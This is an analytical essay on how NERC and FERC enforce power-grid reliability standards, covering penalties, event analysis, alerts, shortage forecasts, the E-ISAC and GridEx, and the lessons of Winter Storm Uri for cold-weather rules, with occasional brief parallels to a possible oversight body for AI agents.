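The charge of leniency rests mainly on how many violations carry no fine and how small the fines usually are. The regulators are also close to the industry, as critics of NERC's governance point out. But a small fine can still be enough to deter a violation. Suppose that a company could avoid spending C on required work, with probability p that someone would discover the omission. If caught, the company would have to do the work anyway and pay a fine F. Doing the work at the start is then cheaper if:

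F > C × (1 − p) / p

For work that costs $1 million, a fine of about $111,000 is enough to deter a company from skipping it if the chance of discovery is 90%, but the fine has to exceed $1 million if the chance is 50%. The calculation leaves out the money a company saves by delaying the work, as well as legal costs, damage to its reputation and the harm a blackout would do to its own business. It suggests that Georgia Power's $175,000 penalty could deter a fairly large omission if discovery were nearly certain, but not if audits often missed such omissions. This supports FERC's decision to keep regular audits.

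When an investor-owned utility is fined, its shareholders bear most of the cost, because regulators generally don't let it pass the penalty on to customers. But a cooperative such as Associated Electric has no outside shareholders, so its members pay the fine through their electricity bills.

Self-reporting is another reason for leniency towards minor violations. A company that expected a fine for every small mistake might stop looking for them. But this approach makes the number of reports hard to interpret. WECC lists strong internal controls among the causes of frequent self-reporting, along with new versions of standards and problems that affect several related companies. A region with many reported violations may therefore have careful companies, careless ones or new rules.

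Companies complained that NERC's early system took trivial paperwork mistakes too seriously. A missing record of a relay test could create weeks of work for a company even if an engineer had done the test. In 2011, NERC's technical advisers recommended basing monitoring and enforcement on risk so that companies could "focus more on reliability and less on administrative aspects". FERC had argued in 2010 that auditors need records to confirm that a company has complied, and that keeping them may make the company more careful about the work.

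Both sides have a point. Without a record, an auditor can't tell whether a test was done. But NERC demanded far more evidence in 2008 than an auditor needed to establish that. The later programmes kept the basic record and dropped most of the legal documents, which answered much of the complaint. They were slow to reduce delays, however, and the average age of an open violation fell only from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013.

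Fear of penalties can also slow the writing of standards, because voters may oppose a useful draft that they expect to break by accident. NERC therefore proposed in late 2024 to suspend ordinary enforcement of some new standards for a period after they take effect, so that companies could discuss early difficulties openly. *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025) describes NERC training companies and regional staff in the new process. NERC also published a guide to classifying the causes of violations, which should make it easier to tell whether a violation came from a careless company or a badly written standard.

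A body that supervised AI agents would probably face many more minor violations than NERC did in 2008, since one faulty update could make thousands of agents break the same rule. It would need a risk-based system from the start, and it should count all the violations caused by a shared fault as one case.

### Whether enforcement improved reliability

The record of blackouts caused by trees is the best evidence that mandatory standards worked. Trees helped start the 2003 blackout, and investigators traced two Western blackouts in the summer of 1996 partly to them. NERC now has a binding standard on trees near transmission lines, and First and Faugust report that no tree contact caused a cascade in the two decades before their 2025 article. The worst tree-related outage in that time, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and 270 MW of demand but affected only one company's system and one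 neighbouring system.

First and Faugust decline to say whether the rarity of cascades from the old causes is due to the standards or to "sheer luck". A rough calculation shows why the question is hard to settle. If tree-related cascades happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is:

P = e^(−rt)

The standards became mandatory in mid-2007, about 18 years before First and Faugust wrote. Three such blackouts in the decade to 2003 would give r = 0.3 and a chance of about 0.5% of having none in those 18 years, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But three in the 38 years since the 1965 blackout would give r = 0.079 and a chance of 24%. The two blackouts in 1996 were weeks apart in the same region, and counting them as one event raises the chances to about 3% and 39%. The result depends heavily on which years one counts, and choosing a bad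 decade exaggerates the risk.

Even if the improvement wasn't luck, penalties might not be the cause. The 2003 blackout frightened utilities into cutting back trees before anyone could fine them, and aerial surveys have made dangerous trees easier to find. The binding rule probably made some difference, because contact between a tree and a line is easy to detect and the line's owner can clearly prevent it. But nobody has separated the rule's effect from those of the blackout and the surveys.

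The record is worse for the other two problems that investigators found in 2003, inadequate tools and training. In the Florida blackout of 2008 and the Southwest blackout of 2011, both after the standards became mandatory, operators lacked important information about their own systems. An auditor can check that a control room has the required software and trained staff, but checking whether the staff will recognise an unfamiliar emergency is much harder. Enforcement therefore seems to work best where a standard requires a measurable result.

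National outage figures are weak evidence of how well NERC's regulation works, because most outages happen on local lines that NERC doesn't regulate. Macey and colleagues cite a tenfold increase in major US outages between the mid-1980s and 2012, but most of that period came before mandatory standards.

FERC has repeatedly asked NERC for better evidence. In 2014 it found it "difficult to gauge the direct benefit" that the find-and-fix programme had for reliability. The next year it asked for measures of actual improvement, such as faster detection and repair of minor violations. In December 2024 it ordered NERC to develop a full set of measures for its standards and enforcement programmes. NERC's response, *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025), contains measures for both.

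Processing times and backlogs are useful for managing staff, but they can improve while the grid gets less reliable. A better test would track specific failures, such as tree contacts per thousand miles of line or relays that operate when they shouldn't. NERC could compare how these failure rates change after a company's audit with how they change at similar companies whose audits come later. Serious blackouts are too rare to study this way, but the comparison could show whether enforcement reduces the failures that lead to them.

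## Learning from disturbances, sharing threats and holding drills

A disturbance can expose a danger that no standard covers, as the loss of solar generation in California did in 2016. NERC can't penalise a company for breaking a rule that doesn't exist yet, but it needs companies to explain what went wrong, so it has a process for analysing disturbances that doesn't depend on fines. NERC also forecasts power shortages, houses a centre where utilities share information about security threats, and holds a large drill every two years.

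### Reporting a disturbance

Standard EOP-004 requires a company to first send a short notice, usually within 24 hours. The Department of Energy requires a similar report, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six Regional Entities, then contacts the company and encourages it to take part in a fuller, voluntary analysis.

The company proposes a category from 1 to 5 for the event. The thresholds below come from version 4.0 of NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019), and NERC has since issued version 5.0.

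| Category | Unintended loss of load or generation | Unintended island | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW or more of wind, solar or battery output, interrupted by the plants' own controls | 100–999 MW | A control centre loses monitoring for 30 minutes, badly enough to affect decisions |
| 2 | 300 MW or more of firm customer load for over 15 minutes | 1,000–4,999 MW | The grid exceeds an IROL for longer than the permitted time |
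| 3 | 2,000 MW or more | 5,000–10,000 MW | Florida separates from the Eastern Interconnection |
| 4 | 5,001–9,999 MW | Over 10,000 MW | None |
| 5 | 10,000 MW or more | No separate threshold | None |

FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 would probably have counted as a Category 1 event even if every line had stayed in service. Companies can also report smaller events that might interest others.

For every qualifying event, the company writes a brief report and sends it to its Regional Entity, which forwards it to NERC. Events in Category 3 and above need a full analysis of the sequence, the causes and the repairs. The company and the Regional Entity may first meet to agree on the depth of the analysis, the deadlines and who will do the work. They can choose a deeper analysis than is usual for the category, which matters because people may learn more from a near miss than from a large outage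 with an obvious cause.

The Regional Entity's role in setting an investigation's scope is a useful check. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. A company would find it harder to leave out such a topic if an outside body helped set the scope.

### From a cause to a lesson

Companies describe the causes of each event in ordinary words, and NERC assigns codes to them so that analysts can count similar causes across many events. NERC requires the people who assign the codes to have formal training in root-cause methods (NERC, 2020). In the West, NERC and WECC discuss the codes with the company (Wahlstrom, 2024, *Event And Performance Analysis Subcommittee*).

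The codes form a tree. One branch, for example, covers training and divides into missing training, poor methods and poor materials. Another branch, AZ in NERC's *Cause Code Quick Reference* (2020), is for reports with too little information to establish the cause. It includes a code for reports that describe what happened but not why.

NERC could use that branch to check its own process. If a growing share of reports ended up there, companies would probably be filling in forms without investigating much. NERC's *Attributes of a Quality Event Analysis Report* (2015) warns that poor work at one step lowers the quality of every later step, so careful coding can't make up for a shallow report.

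If others could learn from the event, the company drafts a "lesson learned". Technical groups and NERC staff review it before NERC publishes it. NERC's website has lessons going back to 2010. The lessons leave out confidential information, and in practice usually the company's name, which makes it easier for the company to be frank.

NERC's process also keeps information about a particular manufacturer out of a lesson unless someone has discussed it with that manufacturer. Without that information, another owner may not realise that it has the same faulty equipment, which matters for common-mode failures in particular. A lesson about AI agents that left out the name of the model would have the same weakness.

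### How far the separation from enforcement goes

The analysts look for causes and don't set penalties. But NERC's process document offers companies confidentiality without immunity. A US company that takes part accepts that NERC may give its reports to a government authority on request, and FERC can open its own investigation. Companies that take part must still file any mandatory reports.

Companies have the least protection after the largest failures, when a frank account would be most valuable. After the 2011 Southwest blackout, for example, FERC and NERC published a detailed account of the causes and later reached penalty settlements with several of the organisations involved. Full immunity, however, would let a company escape a penalty for serious negligence by reporting it. A promise not to penalise honest mistakes that companies report promptly and fix would probably bring most of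 the benefit of immunity.

### From Odessa to a binding rule

On 4 June 2022, a disturbance near Odessa, Texas, disconnected several solar plants and several conventional ones. The grid lost 2,555 MW of generation, enough to make it a Category 3 event. According to NERC's *Quick Reference Guide*, NERC and Texas RE published a joint staff report and worked with ERCOT and the plants' owners on the causes and repairs.

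The event was one of 13 since 2016 in which NERC found problems with inverters. MRO's *Inadequate inverter performance and modeling* notes that NERC's analysis of each one identified new problems, including control systems that interfered with each other. Plants kept failing even though NERC was learning a lot from these analyses.

When a published lesson isn't enough, NERC can send an alert to the companies on its register. NERC's *About Alerts* describes three levels:

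- A Level 1 "industry advisory" is for information, and recipients don't have to reply.
- A Level 2 "recommendation" proposes specific actions, and recipients must reply.
- A Level 3 "essential action" also calls for a reply, and NERC's board must approve it first, as ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert* explains.

NERC can send an alert much faster than it can write a standard, but a company can reply that it won't take the recommended action without breaking a standard. NERC issued its first Level 3 alert in 2023, on preparing for cold weather, after three severe winter events in five years (reported by Utility Dive). It later issued one on inverters and, in May 2026, the one on data centres.

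The inverter alert followed ten major event reports and several Level 2 alerts. Certrec's *NERC Level 3 Alert* says it was issued because too few companies had voluntarily supplied the data needed for computer models, and many plant owners couldn't get the information they needed about their own equipment.

FERC had already ordered new standards in 2023. An appendix to its order, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources*, lists the NERC documents it drew on. One result was PRC-030-1, which will make failure analysis mandatory for these plants. According to MRO, the standard requires owners to identify, analyse and correct the kinds of failures seen since 2016. NERC filed it with FERC on 4 November 2024, 29 months after the Odessa disturbance.

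The voluntary process also helped NERC choose a threshold for mandatory reports. The team revising EOP-004 wanted companies to report sudden losses of 500 MW or more from plants with inverters, the figure already used in Category 1. NERC's *EOP-004-5 Technical Rationale* (2024) counts about 11 such events from January 2020 to June 2023, roughly three a year across North America. The drafters could therefore show that the rule would produce few reports. A new body for AI agents could likewise test its thresholds against voluntary reports before making them binding.

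### Forecasting shortages

NERC also assesses whether there will be enough power. It publishes an assessment before each summer and winter, and an annual one covering the next ten years. A separate *State of Reliability* report covers the previous year.

The simplest measure is the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

The margin doesn't show how often a shortage is likely, so NERC also uses studies that simulate weather, demand and breakdowns. Moura and Hegerle (2026), in *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, list "one day in ten years" among the criteria. If pᵢ is the probability of a shortage on day i, the sum over a year should satisfy:

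Σpᵢ ≤ 0.1

This test counts days, so a brief shortage in one town counts as much as one that leaves a whole region without power until evening. NERC therefore also applies criteria for the amount of load that would go unserved.

The ten-year assessment published in January 2026 projected that summer peak demand would rise by 224 gigawatts (GW) and winter peak demand by 245 GW, up from 132 and 149 GW in the previous edition. Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* attributes most of the growth to data centres and the digital economy. PJM's reserve margin was expected to fall from nearly 30% in 2026 to about 14% in 2030, and MISO's from 11% to 4% (Kearney and McLaughlin, *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*).

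These projections used plans from mid-2025, and both demand and construction can change quickly. John Moura, who directs NERC's assessments, said they showed a "risk trajectory—not certainties". NERC had already excluded speculative data-centre projects.

The summer assessment in May found enough power everywhere for normal conditions. It rated New England, the Northwest and Saskatchewan at elevated risk in more extreme conditions, even though companies had added over 58 GW of generating capacity in a year (Energy Central). Brooks (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*, disputed the two US ratings. She counted more of the projects likely to connect, along with imports that neighbouring areas had not guaranteed, and found enough power in both regions.

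Environmental groups commissioned Brooks's review, and unguaranteed imports may disappear if a heatwave covers both areas. But her approach shows how much a rating depends on what NERC decides to count. A quiet summer can't settle the argument either. The elevated rating concerned conditions expected about once a decade. If two regions each had a 10% chance of such conditions, independently, both would escape them in 81% of summers:

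0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

NERC could test its ratings over many years and regions by publishing how often shortages or emergency measures followed each rating. It should compare the ratings with the weather that occurred, because a mild season is a poor test of a forecast for extreme heat.

The June *State of Reliability* report was based on actual performance. Conventional power plants had a forced outage (unplanned breakdown) rate of 9.2% in 2025, compared with the usual 7–8% (American Public Power Association (2026)). Coal plants' unavailable energy rose by 39.8 terawatt-hours, equivalent to losing about 4,500 MW continuously for a year. NERC also recorded two occasions when data centres cut demand by more than 1,000 MW.

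A small rise in breakdowns can remove much of a region's spare capacity. Suppose a region has 115 GW of conventional plants and a peak demand of 100 GW. With 7.5% of capacity out of service, it has 6.4 GW to spare at peak. With 9.2% out of service, it has 4.4 GW, or 31% less.

The winter assessment in November was more encouraging about supply. The number of areas at elevated risk fell from seven to three, according to iEnergeia, a Greek energy news site relaying US coverage. But demand was expected to rise in 21 of the 23 areas NERC assessed (Skinner (2026), in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, reported that limits on transmission and on the pipelines that supply gas to power stations could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and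 New England.

### Warnings without the power to build

NERC can warn of a shortage but can't order new capacity. Utilities, state regulators, market operators and investors decide what to build. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that supply and demand remained the "central challenge" (Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*).

The Department of Energy has stronger emergency powers. It can order a power station to run, and grid operators can ask it for authority to make large customers switch to their own generators as a last resort. The Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups challenged an order concerning TransAlta's Centralia plant in a motion for rehearing and a stay.

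An advantage of separating the forecaster from the builder is that NERC doesn't profit from a project that its warning helps to justify, though Macey and colleagues point out that some of the companies that supply its data do. A disadvantage is that everyone can agree with a warning while waiting for someone else to pay.

### A sharing centre inside the regulator

NERC's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) deals with deliberate threats. Utilities send it reports of suspicious emails, attempts to break into their networks, and damage or unusual activity at substations. Its analysts look for patterns and warn other members, usually without naming the company that was attacked.

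The E-ISAC also works with the Department of Energy to manage the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, a network-monitoring programme. Participating utilities install devices that collect data about traffic crossing the edge of their networks. Analysts at a national laboratory compare the data with government intelligence, some of it classified, and the utilities receive warnings based on the results. An analyst who sees many companies' traffic can recognise a campaign that may appear to a single company as only a few odd connections.

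NERC bars E-ISAC staff from passing members' information to its compliance and enforcement staff. Without that rule, a utility that asked for help with an intrusion might be giving NERC evidence that it had broken a cybersecurity standard.

Some companies may still hesitate, because both groups ultimately answer to NERC's leadership. The E-ISAC advises companies in confidence, but it also receives mandatory reports. ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2024) reminded companies that standard CIP-008 requires them to report cybersecurity incidents to the E-ISAC and to the federal cybersecurity agency.

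Threat information can also influence future rules. FERC has asked NERC to explain how it decides whether to use E-ISAC information in developing standards. It also asked about the centre's performance measures and the role of its Member Executive Committee, an advisory group formed from a council of electricity industry leaders. Using threat reports to improve standards seems sensible, provided NERC removes details that identify the victim. If NERC didn't use the reports this way, it would be collecting evidence of a shared weakness and leaving the rules unchanged.

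The E-ISAC gets stable funding through NERC's compulsory charges, and NERC already knows every company on its register. An independent centre might earn more trust, but if it relied on membership fees, it might lose the small utilities that most need its help. The present arrangement is defensible as long as the barrier holds, though outsiders have little way to check that it does. Regular independent audits of who has seen members' reports would give better assurance than a code of conduct alone.

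### GridEx

The E-ISAC runs GridEx, an exercise first held in November 2011 and repeated every two years. The scenario is a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state (SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*). Planners send participants scripted developments, such as a loss of communications or damage to a substation. Each organisation responds from its own workplace under its own emergency plans, without switching real equipment. Senior industry and government figures then discuss the wider crisis in a separate tabletop exercise.

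Utilities, government agencies and companies from related industries such as gas and telecommunications take part in GridEx. In 2023, GridEx VII involved more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. GridEx VIII, held on 18–20 November 2025, drew more than 370 organisations, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association (2025)).

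Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, and more Canadian companies joined. SecurityWeek noted that earlier exercise reports had recommended both changes. The E-ISAC made participation easier by offering materials for utilities without enough staff for a full exercise (MRO's *GridEx VIII new tools more players and options for every sized utility* (2025)). The organisers clearly acted on the recommendations, though these concerned attendance rather than the ability to restore power.

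NERC published its findings and non-binding recommendations on 2 March 2026. It recommended that military bases and the electricity industry develop a shared understanding of how much reliable power critical defence sites need. It also recommended that reliability coordinators and the industry's leadership council communicate better with each other (ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*).

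Communication had also been a problem in the previous exercise, GridEx VII, and the recommendations that followed covered emergency voice and data links and coordination between government and industry. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, said that lessons were no use "if we don't put them into practice" (Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*). The tabletop participants met again the following March to agree on the recommendations, and some companies had begun to carry them out.

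People may have acted on the first exercise's recommendations even though the next exercise had similar findings. The scenarios were different, and a harder exercise should find new weaknesses. The exercises would be easier to judge if the E-ISAC published who was responsible for each recommendation, what they had done and whether the next exercise tested it.

### Whether failures become less common

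Some of NERC's results are encouraging. Hurricane Helene caused record transmission outages in 2024, but the high-voltage system recovered in half the average time for earlier Category 4 hurricanes. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that generators also performed better in major winter storms that year and that operators didn't have to cut off any customers. Performance during the hardest winter week improved again in 2025.

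Lessons, alerts and better forecasts may have contributed, but utilities also had better equipment, generators faced mandatory cold-weather standards, and every storm is different. *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026) quotes Robb as saying that the grid "continues to face serious reliability risks" in winter. The results are consistent with learning, but they don't show which routine helped or by how much.

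Counts of events are even harder to interpret. WECC tracks the severity of events each quarter and the number in Category 2 or above. It counts only events that companies report and analyse through NERC's process, so the region would look safer if companies stopped taking part.

The inverter case is better evidence of the limits of voluntary learning. Years of detailed reports didn't stop plants from disconnecting, but FERC and NERC used the reports to decide what the new standards should cover. This suggests that event analysis is more useful for finding problems than for getting companies to pay for repairs.

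Relay errors have also been on NERC's list of risks since 2009. The annual *State of Reliability* report gives their rate but discusses their causes only in general terms, a weakness recorded in NERC's *RSTC Agenda* (2024). ReliabilityFirst puts more work into the same kind of data, which gives engineers something to fix. Its engineers review companies' reports every quarter, and the companies resubmit those that need correction or clarification (ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025)).

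NERC could measure learning more directly by tracking how often new events have causes that its published lessons already cover. Frequent repeats would suggest that companies aren't reading the lessons or aren't acting on them. NERC would also need to check that it ranks the lessons sensibly. After a severe freeze in 2011, it knew that cold could disable many power stations at once, but the danger stayed low on its list of priorities for years.

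## Winter Storm Uri and the limits of the regulator's reach

The danger returned in February 2021 with Winter Storm Uri. Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central United States broke down, lost output or failed to start a total of 4,124 times, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). In the area served by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, equal to nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand.

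Freezing caused 44.2% of the failures and fuel problems caused 31.4%. Mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as the temperature fell, caused 21.1%. These are percentages of incidents rather than megawatts, across three grid operators' areas. In ERCOT's area alone, freezing caused about 48%.

Much of the lost generation was caused by small parts freezing. Many power stations measure pressure through narrow tubes of water. If the water freezes, the control system gets a false reading and may shut the plant down. One Texas coal unit tripped at 577 MW because frozen tubes gave a false water level in its boiler. Ice on turbine blades stopped many wind farms. FERC and NERC estimated that protecting these instruments and turbine blades could have cut the affected capacity in ERCOT by 67%, though that figure seems to cover only freezing failures.

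### The early hours of 15 February

ERCOT aimed to keep at least 2,300 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover the loss of its two largest units at once. In the three hours after about 10 p.m. on 14 February, roughly 6,000 MW more generation failed. The cold was disabling units across the state, a common-mode failure too large for that reserve to cover.

| Time | Frequency | Event | Total cuts ordered |
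|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | ERCOT orders utilities to start cutting off customers | 1,000 MW |
| 1:26 a.m. | 60.001 Hz | Frequency recovers briefly | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | More plants have failed, and ERCOT orders a second cut | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | Third order | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 a.m. | Below 59.4 Hz | A nine-minute timer starts on many generators | 5,000 MW |
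| 1:54 a.m. | 59.304 Hz | Lowest point | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.401 Hz | Fourth order, and the timer stops | 8,500 MW |
| 2:02 a.m. | Above 60 Hz | A fifth order, given at 2:00, is taking effect | 10,500 MW |

The ERCOT grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation to protect it from damage, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

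Automatic load shedding helped little because its first stage was set at 59.3 Hz. The frequency fell low enough to start the generators' timer but stayed just too high to trigger that stage, although relays on about 276 MW of load operated anyway. Because the plants failed one after another, operators had time to cut load by hand.

By 7 p.m. ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, and some cuts remained in force for over 70 hours. Utilities normally rotate such outages between neighbourhoods, but they struggled to rotate these because they had planned for much smaller ones. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. KeyFacts Energy, republishing an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, estimated the toll at more than 700. Analysts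 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the loss to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

### Where federal power stopped

FERC does not regulate ERCOT's wholesale prices or market rules, because its authority over those depends on interstate trade and ERCOT's separate grid lies within Texas. But section 215's reliability provisions cover Texas power companies as they do companies elsewhere. Texas RE audits these companies, and Griffin told them in *Extreme Weather Response Risk Element* that the latest cold-weather standard is among the auditors' priorities for 2026.

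ERCOT's special status doesn't explain why so many plants were unprepared, because in February 2021 no federal standard required any power station in the country to protect against cold. NERC could have written one. According to First and Faugust, FERC in 2023 rejected the argument that section 215 doesn't allow a rule requiring freeze protection at existing plants. FERC held that the law only stops NERC from requiring companies to build or enlarge capacity.

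NERC therefore could not have ordered Texas, or any other state, to keep more spare power stations. FERC also refused to settle how owners would recover the cost of freeze protection, because it considered rates separate from reliability. In most of the country, owners can raise that question with FERC in a rate case, but in ERCOT cost recovery depends on the state and its market.

Texas regulators had largely left power companies to protect their own plants from winter weather. The companies filed declarations that they had prepared for winter, but about 82% of the ERCOT companies that filed one had at least one generating unit fail or lose output because of freezing. FERC and NERC questioned how ERCOT checked these preparations and how the state's Public Utility Commission enforced them.

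### The warning of 2011

A freeze in February 2011 had cut off power to 1.3 million customers at its peak and 4.4 million over three days (NERC's *Standards Announcement* (2012)). FERC, NERC and Texas RE investigated, and one of their recommendations was that companies consider designing new plants to run at the lowest temperature recorded in the nearest city. In September 2012 NERC's Standards Committee accepted a request for a binding standard and put it out for comment.

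Some of the industry objected. In NERC's *Comments Received* (2012), PJM's operating committee argued that owners should know what their plants can do in the cold and tell grid operators, but that there will always be times when operators can't serve all customers. On this view, the rules should keep the grid from collapsing but need not guarantee supply. The distinction is useful, but it didn't hold in 2021, when a shortage of generation nearly caused a collapse.

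On 2 April 2013, NERC staff told the drafting team, which was about to publish a revised request, that two NERC committees wanted the work to stop. According to NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013), the committees traced the 2011 failures to companies "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices" and thought a voluntary guideline would deal with that. The drafting team recognised that most of the industry agreed. The Standards Committee rejected the request on 5 June.

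One of the two committees, which ranks risks for NERC, published its reasons in July. It called extreme weather a "low priority" and the effects of the 2011 freeze isolated. First and Faugust call NERC's decision "perhaps one of the most regrettable missteps" in its history. The committee had evidence against its view at the time. Texas had severe freezes in 1983 and 1989, and the 1989 freeze brought lower temperatures to Houston than Uri later did.

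The guideline offered concepts that "may be considered" when a company wrote a winter programme (NERC's *Winter Preparation Webinar*, 2013). Cold weather disabled many plants again in 2014 and 2018. In 2018 no one lost power because of a shortage, but MISO would have had to cut off customers if it had lost its largest unit. The 2019 inquiry into that event found that a third of the plant owners and operators it surveyed still had no winter provisions. After Uri, over 40% of those questioned in ERCOT and MISO's southern area said they had not adopted specific recommendations from 2011 or from the guideline.

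The abandoned standard might not have prevented the disaster. Only 7% of the generating units in ERCOT had no winter plan in 2021, and across the region 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures the owners had said their units could withstand. A rule that only required a plan would have left many of these plants exposed. To do much good, the standard would have had to require working equipment, and someone would have had to inspect that equipment.

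### Four versions of a rule

NERC began work on its first binding cold-weather standard before Uri, in response to the inquiry into the 2018 event. Even after Uri, its Standards Committee voted to delay a request for tougher rules, despite a plea from NERC vice president Howard Gugel (RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Delays Action on Cold Weather SAR*).

| Standard | FERC approval | What it added | What remained weak |
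|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2 | August 2021 | Plans for cold weather, with yearly inspections and training | No duty to upgrade a plant that couldn't withstand a set temperature |
| EOP-012-1 | February 2023 | Freeze protection, and plans to correct faults | Owners could exempt themselves, and some repairs had no deadline |
| EOP-012-2 | June 2024 | Revisions that FERC had ordered | Exemptions were still ambiguous and repair times too long |
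| EOP-012-3 | September 2025 | Outside review of every exemption, and firmer deadlines | Some exemptions depend on a judgement about a plant's finances |

Industry voters rejected EOP-012-2 twice, according to RTO Insider's *Standards Committee Authorizes Shortened Ballots*, and NERC filed it on the last day FERC allowed. NERC's board used Rule 321 for the next version, EOP-012-3, which took effect on 1 October 2025, more than 14 years after the 2011 freeze.

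Under EOP-012-3, owners have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new measures. An owner that found in October 2025 that it needed new equipment could have until October 2029, or longer if the Regional Entity grants an extension. During an extension, the standard doesn't require the owner to tell grid operators what the plant can't do. This seems a strange omission, since operators have to plan for cold weather.

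An owner can also claim an exemption if the cost of protection would make it close a plant early or abandon a new one. The exemption has a purpose, since a closed plant can't supply power in cold weather. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the ISO/RTO Council, which represents grid operators, objected that a reviewer can't verify such a claim objectively. The owner knows far more about the plant's finances than the reviewer does. FERC approved the standard and ordered NERC to report on it every two years (FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025)).

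### What Texas changed, and how it held up

Texas acted sooner, passing Senate Bill 3 in 2021. The law required winter preparation at power plants and at gas facilities that the state designates as critical to them. ERCOT began inspecting plants and transmission sites. *Weatherization Overview* (Kezell, 2026) reports 324 inspections in the first winter after Uri, 774 in the next and 509 in 2025–26. ERCOT gave companies time to correct a fault in 75 cases in the winter of 2022–23 and in none in 2025–26. The drop suggests better preparation, though ERCOT may also have changed which sites it inspected.

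Winter Storm Fern tested the changes in January 2026. ERCOT declared no energy emergency and ordered no systemwide outages (ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026)). ERCOT ranked Fern the third most severe of six storms it compared, but the share of generating capacity forced out of service was smallest during Fern (ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026)). Nearly 40,000 homes and businesses lost power, mostly because ice damaged local lines in East Texas (Latitude Media's *Armed with new batteries and winterized plants, ERCOT survives Fern* (2026)).

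Winter protection was not the only reason Texas fared better in Fern than in Uri. Texas had added many batteries since 2021, and Fern was shorter. ERCOT also asked the US Department of Energy for an emergency order that would let plants run at full output despite environmental limits (ERCOT (2026)). The department separately ordered ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites, according to the American Energy Alliance (2026), an advocacy group.

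FERC and NERC found no significant disruptions across the country during Fern and a second storm, Gianna. They credited better preparation, the new standards and the emergency orders (FERC). But Robb, NERC's chief executive, said several problems had "brought the system close to the edge".

### The gas supply

Section 215 doesn't cover gas wells, processing plants or pipelines, so NERC can require a gas-fired power station to protect its instruments but can't protect the station's fuel supply. During Uri, gas output in Texas fell by about 70%. Gas shortages caused 27.3% of the generating failures that FERC and NERC counted.

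The power cuts then made the gas shortage worse. Wells had begun to freeze about a week before ERCOT's first cuts. When utilities cut electricity, some gas facilities also stopped, and power stations lost more fuel. A utility could exempt a gas site from the cuts only if the site's owner had told it the site was critical. The 2011 inquiry had already recommended that utilities review which gas facilities they should keep supplied.

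A register of the services that AI agents depend on would likewise work better if both suppliers and customers had to report critical links.

Pipeline companies blame part of the problem on how power stations buy gas. The companies mostly build pipelines for customers who pay for guaranteed delivery, while many power stations use cheaper contracts that the supplier can interrupt. Only 29% of the gas-fired units that failed during Uri had guaranteed contracts for both the gas and its delivery. FERC and NERC did not compare this with the share among units that kept running, so the figure doesn't show how much such contracts help. Even a power station with guaranteed contracts can lose its supply if gas wells freeze.

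Gas supply held up better in Winter Storm Fern, with only moderate falls in production. But Goggin (2026), a consultant, testified to Congress that a quarter of gas-fired capacity in SPP's area was out of service at the storm's peak demand, compared with 1% of wind capacity. New England's gas-fired plants relied for several days on deliveries of liquefied gas (Power Magazine). FERC and NERC called for more gas infrastructure and better coordination between the gas and electricity industries, but neither has the authority under section 215 to require these changes.

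### Whether Texas should stay apart

The record since 2021 gives Texans a decent argument for running their own grid. ERCOT had inspectors at power plants before FERC approved the first version of EOP-012. The Texas legislature can also regulate both gas wells and power stations, which NERC can't. Federal market regulation didn't guarantee winter preparation either. In SPP's area, where FERC regulates the market, 15% of generating units had no winter plan in 2021, about twice the share in ERCOT.

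The counterargument is that Texas had the same powers after 2011 and made little use of them. Texas's grid was also isolated, so ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW over its direct-current links, while MISO's imports from the east reached nearly 13,000 MW, some of which went on to SPP.

| Area | Average generation unavailable | Largest cut to customers for lack of power | Duration of cuts |
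|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 34,000 MW | 20,000 MW | Over 70 hours |
| SPP | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | Over 4 hours |
| MISO South | 14,500 MW | 700 MW | Over 2 hours |
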